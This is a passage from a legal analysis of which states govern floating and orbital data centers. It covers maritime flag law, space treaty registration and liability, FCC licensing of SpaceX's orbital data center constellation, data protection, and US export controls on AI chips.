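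The Ocean-3 generates about 30 kilowatts, enough for perhaps two dozen H100 chips. The commercial version planned for 2027 should generate about 200 kilowatts, so matching the imaginary Del Complex barge would take more than 60 of them. The business is also risky, since two other wave-energy companies went bankrupt or stopped operating in 2025, according to Latitude Media's *Are Thiel-funded floating data centers enough to make wave energy pencil?* (2026).

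Because the Ocean-3 is steered and unanchored, it looks more like a ship than an installation, and it would count as voyaging under the Seasteading Institute's guide. The Florida house case makes this less certain under American law, because the Ocean-3 moves to generate power, not to transport anything. If it is a ship, it needs a flag for the reasons the tanker owners discovered.

The Jerusalem Post's report, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, says the Panthalassa vessel doesn't need permitting because nothing ties it to the seabed. That may be true of some American permits, but it isn't a general exemption. The United States claims sovereign rights over wave energy within 200 nautical miles of its coast, whether or not the vessel using it is anchored. If the vessel entered Canada's zone, the wave energy it used would fall under Canada's rights.

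Lawyers disagree about whether anyone may harvest energy on the high seas. Hutchins argues that because the convention doesn't mention it, it falls under the ordinary freedoms open to every state there. Chatham Partners' *Offshore Wind in High Seas* (2019) argues that the current framework would prohibit wind farms there until states agree on new rules. Hutchins's view seems better for a drifting vessel, because it doesn't need a permanent site, which no state has the authority to grant.

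Panthalassa is still subject to American law. Pulse 2.0's *Panthalassa Raises $140 Million Series B To Power AI Computing At Sea* notes that the company is a public benefit corporation with its headquarters and pilot factory in and around Portland. The United States can regulate it on the basis of nationality wherever its vessels go, and can send officials to its offices. The obstacles the company avoids by going to sea are mostly local, such as zoning boards, neighbors and the queue for a grid connection.

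The other ventures in TechSpot's *The race to build AI data centers at sea faces rough waters* (2026) have an even closer connection to some state:

| Company | Plan | Who would govern it |
|---|---|---|
| Mocean Energy (Scotland) | Wave- and solar-powered floats far offshore, linked by satellite | The coastal state if moored in its zone; Britain through the company |
| DeepGreen Holdings (United States) | Tidal-powered servers on the seabed off Maine and Alaska | The United States, from which it has sought federal permits |
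| Mitsui O.S.K. Lines (Japan) | A ship moored in port | The port state, alongside the flag state |

Developers of the larger designs are also seeking approval from established maritime bodies. The Singapore shipbuilder Seatrium has obtained approval in principle for a 30-megawatt floating data center from Bureau Veritas, the trade magazine Offshore reported. Bureau Veritas is a classification society, a private body that checks ships and platforms against technical standards. Insurers commonly require this kind of approval, and a company that wants to borrow money for such a platform has a strong incentive to keep its documents in order.

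Article 94 assumes that a ship has a master and officers aboard whom the flag state can hold responsible. If a ship has no crew and the people in charge work in a control room in another country, the flag state may have difficulty exercising its authority over them. *Exercising Flag State Jurisdiction over Land-Based Remote Operation Centres* examines this problem. If Panthalassa registered its vessels in Liberia and steered them from Oregon, Liberia would have exclusive jurisdiction over them on the high seas, but its inspectors would need American consent to enter the control room, while American officials could get a warrant.

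## Which state governs a computer in orbit

A satellite's owner has less choice over where to register it than a shipowner does, because only a state that took some part in the launch may register a satellite. The space treaties also hold states responsible for what their companies do in orbit, whereas the law of the sea mostly does not hold states responsible for what their ships do.

### What the treaties provide

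The main rules are in three articles of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which more than 110 states have joined. Under Article II, no state may appropriate outer space by claiming sovereignty, using or occupying it, or any other means. A state therefore cannot own a region of space, but it can still govern its own satellites and citizens there. People who call orbit lawless often rely on Article II alone.

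Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes each state internationally responsible for its "national activities in outer space", including those of private companies. A company's activities require "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". The treaty doesn't define the appropriate state, though most lawyers would include the operator's home state. The duty is unusually heavy, because international law doesn't normally hold states responsible for what private companies do. Article VI was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to reserve space for governments, and the United States, which wanted to let companies in.

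Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers a space object keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it and anyone aboard. Other states may not seize it or interfere with it. They also have no right to inspect it, because the treaty provides for visits only to stations and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies.

People often confuse Articles VI and VIII of the Outer Space Treaty. Article VI makes a state responsible for supervising what its companies do in space, while Article VIII gives a state jurisdiction over the satellites it registers. Usually the same state has both the duty and the jurisdiction. But if a Dutch company operates a satellite on the American register, the Netherlands has to supervise the company, and this duty does not give it jurisdiction over the satellite. The United States has that jurisdiction, but registration alone does not make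 the United States responsible for the company.

The Registration Convention of 1975 allows only a launching state to register a satellite, meaning a state that launches it, procures its launch, or supplies the territory or facility for the launch. If several states qualify, they must agree on one. That state then gives the United Nations the satellite's designation, launch date and place, basic orbit and "general function". It doesn't have to name the customers or describe the computers aboard. The United States registers many commercial satellites with the same stock phrase about practical uses of space technology, and could describe an orbital data center in much the same way.

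### Jurisdiction that a state still has to use

Article VIII allows a state to apply its laws aboard a satellite, but does not itself extend any particular statute there. A British court acquitted Roy and Michael Bates in 1968 for a similar reason, since Parliament could have applied the Firearms Act to Sealand but had not. American courts presume that an act of Congress applies only within American territory unless the act shows otherwise, so Congress has explicitly extended some laws to spacecraft.

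In 1981 Congress added spacecraft on the American register to the places where federal law punishes crimes such as murder, assault and theft. It wrote the statute with astronauts in mind. The law covers a vehicle "in flight", which starts when the external doors close on Earth after people have boarded and ends when a door opens on Earth to let them out. A prosecutor would have trouble applying that definition to a satellite full of servers, which nobody boards.

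Patent law fits computers in orbit better. Since 1990, the United States has treated an invention made, used or sold on a space object under its jurisdiction or control as if this had happened on American soil. The owner of a chip patent could therefore sue over a copy running on an American satellite much as if it were running in Texas. The statute excludes objects and components on a foreign register unless an international agreement includes them.

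Whether American law reaches a satellite depends on the law in question. The federal computer-crime statute protects computers outside the United States if people use them in a way that affects American commerce or communications, so it would almost certainly cover a commercial data center in orbit, even without a clause specific to space.

### American licensing and the missing regulator

Three American agencies license parts of a space business. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launches and reentries. It also reviews payloads and can stop a launch that would endanger public safety, national security or foreign policy interests. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses the radio links. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, part of the Commerce Department, licenses cameras and other sensors that observe the Earth, so a data center without them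 doesn't need its license.

No U.S. agency has general authority over newer space activities such as repairing satellites, mining asteroids or running a data center in orbit. The Biden administration and House Republicans each proposed a fix in 2023, but neither plan became law. In August 2025 President Trump gave the Commerce Department 150 days to propose a way of authorizing these activities. The gap still mattered in November 2026. *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) quotes the American Astronomical Society asking the FCC to protect astronomy "in the absence of another licensing agency" able to do so.

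The FCC has partly filled the gap because nearly every satellite uses radio. In July 2026 it licensed a satellite for Reflect Orbital, a company that plans to sell sunlight reflected from orbit after dark. The FCC's *Order and Authorization* (2026) put this project in two ordinary radio categories, space operation and space research. Later that month the agency overhauled its satellite rules. It required operators to share tracking data and set what it calls "bright-line criteria" for when an application serves the public interest, with closer review only in exceptional circumstances. These changes speed up licensing but make the FCC less likely to examine what a new kind of satellite is for.

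The FCC's authority over orbital data centers could shrink, because satellites increasingly send data to each other by laser, and the FCC doesn't license laser links. An American data center that used no radio could fall outside the FCC's authority, leaving the FAA's payload review as the main federal check before launch. Few operators would go without radio, though, because it still works when clouds block a laser or a satellite is pointing the wrong way.

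### What the FCC granted SpaceX

SpaceX applied to the FCC on 30 January 2026 to launch up to a million satellites that would process data in orbit, a system it calls Starmind. The application described the system as a first step toward a civilization "that can harness the Sun’s full power". The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) opened the application for comment, and Amazon's satellite business, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society objected.

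On 25 November the FCC granted part of the application and deferred part, in what it called the first American authorization of its kind, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026). The license is mostly about radio and deadlines, as the terms given there and in CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* show:

| Subject | The FCC's decision |
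|---|---|
| Orbits | Six permitted, between 500 and 1,002 km up; the proposed system reached 2,000 km |
| Radio | Two frequency bands, only for backup and emergency control of the satellites |
| Interference | SpaceX must stop transmissions that cause harm and cannot claim protection from others' signals |
| Deadlines | One satellite by November 2033; 100,000 by 2035; 500,000 by 2038; all by 2040 |
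| Duration | 15 years from the date SpaceX certifies that its first satellite works |
| Reporting | Twice a year |
| Deferred | A request to dispose of some satellites by means other than burning them up in the atmosphere |

The deferred request affects much of the plan. Four of the six altitude bands are above 600 km, where SpaceX still has to satisfy the FCC about what will happen to dead satellites, according to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026).

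The published accounts of the order mention no condition on the computing itself, such as limits on who may rent the satellites, which AI models may run on them or where the results may go. Congress created the FCC to regulate communications, so it would have a weak basis for imposing such a condition, although it must consider the public interest and has made some licenses depend on national-security agreements with other departments. A company running the same chips in Ohio wouldn't need the FCC's permission for its computing either.

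The license also doesn't guarantee that SpaceX will launch a million satellites. In *SpaceX Won't Put a Million Data Centers in Orbit*, Canales (2026) expects a pilot fleet at most, because of limits on launches, cooling and chip lifespan. SpaceX's goal would take thousands of launches a year. Regulators have cleared about 145 a year for Starship, the rocket it would use, and Starship has reached orbit only twice. Canales used to work for Viasat, one of the objectors, but the launch figures support Canales's doubts. The FCC didn't require a bond that SpaceX would forfeit if it failed to build the satellites, so holding the license costs it little.

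Other states had no vote on this. The first Starmind satellites would fly just below some Canadian ones (Boucher, 2026, *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly*), and Canada cannot order SpaceX to move them. Under Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty, Canada can ask the United States for consultations if it expects harmful interference. The United States must show "due regard" for Canada's interests, but the treaty provides no court to decide whether the United States has done so.

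### Whether environmental law reaches orbit

The sharpest argument over Starmind was about an American statute rather than a treaty. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions. Smith reports that the FCC said in its Starmind order that effects on the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction. The agency granted the license without an environmental review. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, accused the FCC of failing to consider the plan's environmental impact, according to a Washington Post report cited in *FCC Approves One Million Musk Satellites* (Grossman, 2026).

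A 2023 amendment gives the FCC some support by exempting agency decisions whose effects are "located entirely outside of the jurisdiction of the United States". The word "entirely" makes the exemption hard to apply to a million satellites. Old satellites burn up in the atmosphere and leave metal particles there, some of them above American territory, and people in the United States would see the satellites at night. An opponent could add that Article VIII puts a satellite on the American register under American jurisdiction.

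American courts have differed on whether US statutes apply in Antarctica, the nearest comparison on Earth. In January 1993 a federal appeals court applied the environmental statute to a decision to burn waste at an American research station there. Officials had made the decision in the United States, and no foreign sovereign's authority was at stake. In March the US Supreme Court held that Antarctica was a "foreign country" under a different statute, so a widow could not sue the government over her husband's death there. Neither case settles how the environmental statute applies in orbit, although the first is closer to the Starmind dispute.

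Viasat tried to raise the question in 2021 over SpaceX's internet satellites. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that neither Viasat nor another challenger was entitled to bring the environmental claim, and left open whether the statute applied. FCC staff issued the Starmind order under delegated authority, so opponents must ask the commissioners to review it before going to court. Even if the opponents won, the statute would require only a study, and the FCC could then grant the license again.

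### European and Chinese rules

European space laws mostly regulate the operator. France's 2008 law requires a French company to get authorization before it launches a space object, even from abroad, or takes control of one. Britain has licensed the space activities of its nationals and companies since the 1980s. In June 2025 the European Commission proposed an EU Space Act with common rules on debris, cybersecurity and environmental impact. It would also cover foreign operators that serve European customers, so an American data center satellite could need European registration before European companies could use it.

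The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can apply to data processing in orbit, although it doesn't mention orbit. It covers organizations established in the EU, "regardless of whether the processing takes place in the Union or not". A German hospital that analyzed patients' scans on a satellite would have the same duties as if it had used a server in Frankfurt. The regulation also covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behavior there.

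A third provision covers places where a member state's law applies under international law. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, gives the example of a German-registered cruise ship in international waters. The same reasoning should cover a satellite on the French or German register.

The rules on sending data abroad are harder to apply. The GDPR restricts transfers to a "third country", but orbit isn't a country. Under the board's guidance, the test is whether one organization passes data to another in a country outside the EU. By that test, a French company that used its own satellite would not be making a transfer, but one that rented capacity from SpaceX would be sending data to an American company. This seems sensible, because the result depends on who can read the data and not on the position of a satellite that moves several kilometers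 every second.

Chinese government departments issued rules for registering space objects in 2001 and for licensing launches in 2002. The licensing rules cover launches from China and launches abroad of satellites owned by Chinese companies. In May 2025 the company ADA Space and a research institute, Zhejiang Lab, launched the first 12 satellites of a planned orbital computing network of 2,800. China's 2021 personal information law, like the GDPR, applies abroad to companies that serve people in the country or analyze their behavior. Chinese companies must meet extra conditions before providing personal data outside China's borders, but the law does not specify whether a Chinese satellite is inside or outside them.

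### Lax registries, sales in orbit and rented payloads

An operator looking for a flag of convenience in space would have to get around the launching-state rule. Suppose it incorporates in a small state with no space regulator and buys a launch from Florida. The small state can register the satellite only if it is a launching state, and lawyers disagree about whether a private company's purchase means that its state has "procured" the launch. If it does, the small state could register the satellite, but the satellite would still have had to pass the FAA's payload review before launch. The United States would also be a launching state and would share liability for certain kinds of damage, which gives it a reason to find out what it is launching.

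Changing the launch site doesn't help an operator whose own state objects. In 2017 the FCC refused to license four satellites made by Swarm Technologies, an American startup, because they might be too small to track. Swarm launched them anyway in January 2018, on an Indian rocket. The FCC couldn't bring the satellites down, but Swarm agreed to pay $900,000 because it was American and wanted licenses for future satellites.

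Some satellites were never registered, so they have no state of registry. Any state's navy can board a ship without a nationality. Space law has no such rule, so an unregistered satellite is in some ways better protected from interference than a stateless ship. The satellite operator's home state is still responsible for it under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty.

Selling a satellite in orbit can separate control of it from its registration. In 1998 Intelsat, then an organization owned by governments, transferred several working satellites to New Skies, a Dutch company. In 2003 the Netherlands told the United Nations that it was neither their launching state nor their state of registry, but that it was responsible for them under Article VI and had jurisdiction and control under Article VIII. Its claim to jurisdiction and control is hard to reconcile with Article VIII, which gives those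 powers to the state of registry, although the Netherlands was the state that could give the operator orders.

Transfers are easier between launching states. After Britain returned Hong Kong to China in 1997, several communications satellites moved from the British register to the Chinese one. China was entitled to register them because it had launched them. For other sales, the UN General Assembly recommended in 2007 that the state of registry report the new operator and the date of the change. The recommendation isn't binding, and a buyer's state that had no part in the launch still cannot become the state of registry. If an American company sold a data center satellite to a buyer in such a state, the satellite would probably stay on the American register and remain subject to American patent law, even though the buyer controlled it from abroad.

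A foreign customer may also own part of a satellite, as when a Japanese company pays to put its own processor aboard an American one. The Registration Convention treats component parts as space objects too, so Japan and the United States could in principle agree to register the processor and the satellite separately. Under a similar arrangement, each partner in the International Space Station keeps jurisdiction over the modules it registers, and for patent purposes an invention made in a module counts as made in the territory of the state that registered it. Without such an agreement, American jurisdiction over the satellite would extend to the Japanese processor.

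Most customers will rent computing time in orbit, as they do from a data center on land, so they will own no hardware to register. Their home state can still regulate them, and the United States can regulate both the satellite and the company that runs it.

### The legal vacuum and the digital flag state

A company that puts servers in space has to deal with a launching state, a state responsible for supervising it, usually a state of registry, and the states where its customers live. Orbit is therefore not a legal vacuum, but the law does have gaps. The treaties don't specify whose privacy, copyright or AI law governs a computation in orbit. Some national statutes may not apply outside the country's territory, and no US agency is responsible for supervising orbital computing as such. An operator could exploit a gap in a particular statute, but its state could close it by amending the statute.

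The treaties leave open which state's law governs the data and computing aboard a satellite. A proposed "digital flag state" rule would apply the law of the state of registry, by analogy with ships. Courts could look up that state in a public register, and operators would no longer need to guess which of a dozen laws applied. The American patent statute already works roughly this way.

The analogy with ships has weaknesses. A ship carries its cargo from port to port under one flag, but a computing job could be split among laser-linked satellites registered in different states, or move between them every few minutes. A satellite can also be registered months after launch, or never. The state of registry may have little practical control over a satellite that its owner has sold abroad, as in the New Skies case.

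The rule's value depends mostly on whether it would be exclusive. As a default for questions that no other law answers, it would add certainty with few drawbacks, but it would change little because Article VIII already lets the state of registry apply its law. An exclusive rule would require other states to give up claims to jurisdiction based on effects and nationality. The EU, for example, would have to accept that the GDPR no longer protected a German patient's records once the hospital had sent them to a satellite on a permissive state's register. Operators would then have good reason to look for such a state, and customers could get the "different set of laws" that HavenCo had tried to sell.

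## What launching states must pay for

The state that registers a satellite governs it, but under Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty every launching state is liable for damage the satellite causes to other states or their people, whether on the ground, in the air or in space. Flag states have no such general liability for their ships, so a country that became a haven for orbital computers would take on a risk that Panama does not take on when it registers tankers.

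### Four ways to become a launching state

According to *Outer Space, Liability for Damage* (Pedrazzi 2008), a state is a launching state if it launches a satellite, procures its launch, or supplies the territory or the facility for the launch. A different state can meet each of these four tests for the same satellite.

Suppose a South Korean company builds a server satellite for the government of Luxembourg. Luxembourg pays an American company to launch it from Kenya, using a launch pad that Italy owns. Luxembourg procures the launch, the United States launches the satellite through its company, Kenya supplies the territory, and Italy supplies the facility, so all four are launching states. South Korea isn't one, because building a satellite meets none of the tests.

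The United States counts as a launching state here only under one reading of the treaties, because the liability rules don't mention private launches. Most lawyers treat a company's launch as its home state's launch, because Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for what their companies do in space. This reading matters most when a company launches from a ship on the high seas. Some scholars have concluded that the liability rules don't cover such a launch because it takes place on no state's territory, but under the majority view the company's home state is still liable.

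A launching state cannot end its liability for a satellite by selling it. *To Boldly Go Where No Law Has Gone Before* (Perry, 2026) adds that the state stays liable even if someone else seizes control of the satellite. Austria and Denmark therefore require permission for transfers, and Denmark can make the new owner promise to repay any compensation the Danish state has to pay.

### Who pays, and who can claim

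The *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, 1972), known as the Liability Convention, makes a launching state absolutely liable for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight, so the victim's state doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. The launching state can reduce what it owes only by proving that the claimant's side contributed to the damage deliberately or through gross negligence. For damage to another state's satellite in space, a launching state pays only if it, or someone for whom it is responsible, was at fault.

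Launching states are jointly and severally liable, so a claimant can demand the full amount from any one of them, and the convention sets no upper limit on that amount. If the Luxembourg satellite fell on a Canadian town, Canada could claim all the compensation from Kenya, which would then have to recover the other launching states' shares from them. Li (2025), in *Autonomizing Outer Space*, questions whether joint liability is fair when a state only provided the launch site and had no control over an autonomous satellite.

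Only states can make claims under the convention. A company that loses a satellite has to persuade a government to claim on its behalf, normally within a year. If negotiations don't settle the claim within a year, either side can call for a three-member Claims Commission, but its decision is binding only if both sides have agreed to that. The convention also excludes claims for harm to the launching state's own nationals, so an American injured by debris from an American satellite would have to rely on American law.

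### The satellite that fell on Canada

States have made only one claim under the convention. On 24 January 1978 the Soviet military satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada. The Soviet ambassador told Canadian officials that any pollution would be insignificant. Searchers then found debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. All but two of the pieces they recovered were radioactive, some lethally so.

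The debris injured nobody and broke nothing, so Canada had to explain why it had caused "damage". In its statement of claim, reprinted in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), Canada argued that radioactive debris had made part of its territory unfit for use, and that this counted as damage to property. The search and cleanup had cost about C$14 million. Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70, which left out what it would have spent on staff and equipment anyway (Schwartz and Berlin, *After the Fall*, 1982).

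After three rounds of talks in 1980, the Soviet Union agreed in April 1981 to pay C$3 million without admitting liability. Canada recovered about half of its claim and a fifth of its costs, and no commission ruled on its reading of "damage". In 1992 the UN General Assembly declared that compensation for accidents involving nuclear-powered satellites should include search and cleanup costs. That declaration isn't binding, and it wouldn't directly cover a solar-powered data center.

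### What could go wrong with an orbital data center

Under the convention, "damage" covers deaths, injuries, other harm to people's health, and lost or damaged property. A claimant also has to show that a space object caused the damage. Some of the harms that an orbital data center might do would meet only one of these conditions, or neither:

| Harm | Is it "damage"? | Did a space object cause it? |
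|---|---|---|
| Part of a failed server satellite falls on a house | Yes | Yes, and liability is absolute |
| A fragment destroys another country's satellite | Yes | Yes, but a state pays only if it was at fault |
| A server satellite fails and its customers lose business | Probably not | Arguably |
| A hacker uses an orbital server to steal records | Probably not | Disputed |
| A hacker uses one to shut down a hospital's systems, and a patient dies | Yes | Disputed |
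| An AI model running in orbit recommends a fatal dose of a drug | Yes | Disputed |

The drafters had debris in mind, but even a claim over a collision in orbit could be hard to win. The convention doesn't define fault, and satellite operators have no agreed traffic rules to measure it against. Foley Hoag's *Navigating The Challenges Of Data Center Growth* (2026) illustrates this with a near miss between a European Space Agency satellite and a SpaceX Starlink satellite. There was no protocol for deciding which should move, and no consensus on how likely a collision had to be before either should. A software bug had also kept the Starlink operator from seeing that the risk had risen. The agency's head of space safety concluded that nobody was at fault.

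Small fragments are often impossible to trace to any launching state. If a fragment destroyed a server, the convention would cover the hardware but perhaps not the data. *In orbit* (Lupi and de Sá e Frade, 2026) says the space treaties were not designed for data breaches, outages or lost data, which are the losses a data center is most likely to suffer. Perry reads the convention as excluding purely economic loss, though some scholars would include it if it were a foreseeable result of the accident.

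### Whether a computation is "caused by a space object"

The last two rows of the table each involve a death, which meets the definition of damage. The dispute is over causation, because the satellite itself never touches the victim.

*Interpreting "Damage Caused by Space Objects" under the 1972 Liability Convention* (Carpanelli and Cohen, 2013) sets out the case for a broad reading. The convention's preamble promises victims "a full and equitable measure of compensation". Its drafters knew they could not foresee every kind of harm, and the International Court of Justice accepted in 2009 that states sometimes intend a treaty's terms to evolve. The space lawyer Carl Christol thought "caused by" covered the indirect consequences of a satellite's malfunction as well as a direct hit. State practice also offers a little support. The agreement behind the satellite operator Intelsat expressly waived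 liability for faulty telecommunications service, which some read as a sign that the liability would otherwise have existed.

The negotiations support the narrow reading more directly. In June 1971 the American delegate said the convention covered damage "traceable directly to the launching, flight and re-entry of a space object", not remote or indirect damage. Another space lawyer, Stephen Gorove, argued that harm from satellite images comes from whoever misuses the data, not from the satellite. On this view, the convention covers the damage if a television satellite falls on someone's house, but not a libel that the satellite broadcasts.

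Satellite navigation is the closest comparison to an AI model in orbit, because a bad signal can lead a machine on the ground to hurt someone. Bratu (2021), in *Blaming Galileo*, describes a 2019 test in which a security company fed a Tesla false navigation signals. The car was three miles from its exit but slowed abruptly as if the exit were 500 feet away. Kong (2019), in *International Space Law for GNSS Civil Liability*, is reluctant to call a signal a space object because it has no physical substance, but thinks the convention may still apply if there is a causal link. The secretariat of UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental body that works on private law, took the opposite view in 2010 and read the convention as covering only physical collisions.

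The narrow reading seems better for a model that gives bad advice while its hardware works normally. The same model would give the same advice from a server in Ohio, so its position in orbit does not contribute to the injury. States are also unlikely to accept a broad reading. Liability would be absolute because the patient is on the ground, so Kenya could owe compensation for a chatbot's mistake merely because the server was launched from its territory.

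The case would be harder if radiation in orbit corrupted the chip's memory and changed the dose. The satellite would then have malfunctioned because of where it was, which is close to what Christol described. A claimant would still have to prove that radiation caused the error, and nobody could bring the chip back for inspection.

For liability, it matters whether a cyberattack targets a satellite or comes from one. If a hacker takes over a server satellite and crashes it into a city, the launching states owe compensation even though a stranger caused the crash. Bohdan (2020) argues in *Space Law Challenges for Recovery of Damage, Inflicted to Space Objects* that cyber damage to a satellite should count as direct damage too. An attack from a satellite on a hospital is different, because the satellite is only where the attacker's program ran.

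The hospital's government could instead rely on the general law of state responsibility, which requires a state that breaks international law to compensate for any loss that can be valued in money, including lost profits. But it would have to show that the attack was the other state's wrongful act, and Bohdan notes that investigators can often identify the machine behind an attack but hardly ever the person. If the attacker was a customer renting the server, the operator's home state could also argue that the crime was not one of its "national activities in outer space".

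### Licenses, insurance and lax registries

Governments that may have to pay for damage caused by private satellites have good reason to license the operators and pass some of the cost on to them. Britain and Denmark hold operators strictly liable for injuries and property damage on the ground. Sweden requires them to repay the state for any compensation it has to pay others. Austria and the Netherlands require insurance. In the United States, a company that gets a launch or reentry license must insure against the largest reasonably probable loss, and the government covers claims above that amount up to a limit. But this requirement applies only to launch and reentry, and a server satellite spends nearly all of its life in orbit.

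Insurers can be stricter than regulators, since they can raise the price or refuse cover. According to Foley Hoag, Lloyd's of London says there has never been an insurance claim over a satellite collision, so insurers have little experience to help them price the risk. The law firm Jones Walker reports that some insurers are already limiting or excluding cover in low orbits as collisions become more likely.

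A state can register only satellites for which it is a launching state, so each one it registers exposes it to a share of an unlimited liability. That should make a small state hesitate to register satellites it can't supervise, though the practical risk is lower than unlimited liability suggests. States have brought one claim in more than fifty years, and a claimant able to choose between launching states would probably pursue the United States rather than a small state with little money. The small state could also require operators to buy insurance and leave them otherwise unregulated.

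More importantly for data havens, the liability gives a state reason to check whether a satellite can avoid collisions and whether parts of it will survive reentry, but almost no reason to check what its computers are doing. JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026) points out that launching states have no treaty obligation to enforce foreign privacy laws. A state could therefore inspect the hardware carefully, carry good insurance, and still let operators ignore every foreign request for data.

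### What large constellations change

The convention's drafters expected a few governments to launch a few satellites each. Muhammad Rabeet Ali of the University of London argues in an October 2026 paper, *The Cloud Above the Clouds*, that this model no longer fits. According to the paper's abstract, in Legal Theory Blog's *Ali on Mega-Constellations and Orbital Data Centres* (2026), one company owns most of the more than 14,000 active satellites. SpaceX's Starmind plan could add a million. If each lasted five years, about 550 would reach the end of their lives each day, and even a very low failure rate could cause regular accidents.

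Ali sees a second problem: the liability rules are about physical objects, while an orbital data center would mainly store and process data. Ali warns of "orbital regulatory arbitrage", in which the applicable law depends on the registry operators choose rather than where their users are. Privacy laws like the GDPR can prevent this by applying on the basis of where users live, but the liability rules do little to help.

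Ali proposes common safety standards for reentry and a requirement that a satellite have a genuine link to the state that registers it. As the *Saiga* case showed for ships, a genuine-link requirement achieves little unless breaking it has real consequences.

Ali also proposes a compensation fund that covers more than physical damage. It could pay for lost data or an outage without anyone having to decide whether a space object had "caused" it. Perry discusses a narrower fund, for damage from untraceable debris, and finds that even this would be difficult to run, because nobody can predict how much debris each operator will create and an operator that has already paid its contribution has less reason to be careful. Contributions for data losses would be even harder to set, because losses from the same outage could range from nothing to ruinous, depending on the customer.

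Perry also considers making states pay for untraceable debris in proportion to what they have put into orbit. The United States would have to agree to this change, and it would owe a large share. In the meantime, Lupi and de Sá e Frade advise operators and customers to divide these risks by contract and insure against them. These measures can protect a customer whose records disappear, but not the patient in the hospital, who signed no contract and whose family would have to sue the operator or the attacker in an ordinary court.

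## How export controls follow AI chips to sea and into orbit

The liability rules give states little reason to examine what a satellite's computers are doing. American export controls bear more directly on that computing because they regulate advanced chips wherever the chips are, and almost any data center at sea or in orbit would need chips the controls cover.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls chip exports through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which it writes and enforces. The EAR cover exports, which send an item out of the United States; reexports, which send it from one foreign country to another; and in-country transfers, which give it a new user or a new use within the same foreign country. The statute behind the EAR, as quoted in BIS's *Export Administration Regulations* (2024), covers all three, "whether by United States persons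 or by foreign persons". A Malaysian dealer who sells an American chip to a buyer in Thailand may therefore need permission from the US government.

### Which chips American law covers

An item is "subject to the EAR" (the US Export Administration Regulations) if it is in the United States or of American origin. A foreign-made product is also covered if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25%.

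The most important test for AI chips is the foreign direct product rule, because factories in Taiwan make most of them. The rule covers a chip made abroad directly from certain American technology or software, or in a factory whose essential equipment is a product of such technology. In an example from Compute Law Blog, TSMC makes a chip in Taiwan with American design software, and the seller needs an American license if the customer is Chinese, even if the chip has never been in the United States.

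Export controls that follow goods abroad rest on an unusual basis for jurisdiction, since goods, unlike people and companies, have no nationality. In 1982 the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments protested, and a Dutch court ordered the Dutch subsidiary of an American company to honor its contract. The United States lifted the restrictions that November. Whether or not they accept the legal basis for today's rules, chipmakers mostly comply because the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can cut violators off from American technology.

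Most items subject to the EAR need no license. Whether one is required depends on how BIS classifies the item, where it is going, who will use it and for what. Advanced AI chips are in category 3A090, and servers containing them are in 4A090. The main measure used to classify chips is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. A chip is in the strictest class if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its area is small enough relative to that performance.

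BIS adopted these thresholds in October 2023, in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. The original controls, issued a year earlier, also depended on how fast chips could exchange data, so Nvidia designed versions for China with slower connections.

### The rules as of December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened the controls on China in January 2026 and tightened them elsewhere in November. Until January, BIS reviewed applications to send advanced AI chips to China or Macau with a presumption of denial. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for the H200 and weaker chips. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* gives the limits as a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.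 The exporter must certify that American customers have enough supply, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

The January rule relaxes license review only for exports from the United States. BIS still presumes it will deny licenses to reexport or transfer the same chips, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). A company that kept H200s on a ship for a year and then tried to sell them to China would therefore face the stricter policy.

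The November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on the 19th. It formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration that BIS had never enforced. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. It also restored earlier license requirements for three lists of countries:

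| List | Why the countries are on it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| D:1 | National security | Kazakhstan, Vietnam |
| D:4 | Missile technology | Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates |
| D:5 | American arms embargo | China, Russia, Iran |

Exporters now also need a license to ship AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Shipments to American companies operating in these countries are exempt if the exporter reports them. The rule's most novel part covers customers who rent chips instead of buying them.

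### Chips bound for a ship

License requirements depend partly on the destination country, but the high seas belong to no country. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) address this only piecemeal, through rules written for other kinds of cargo.

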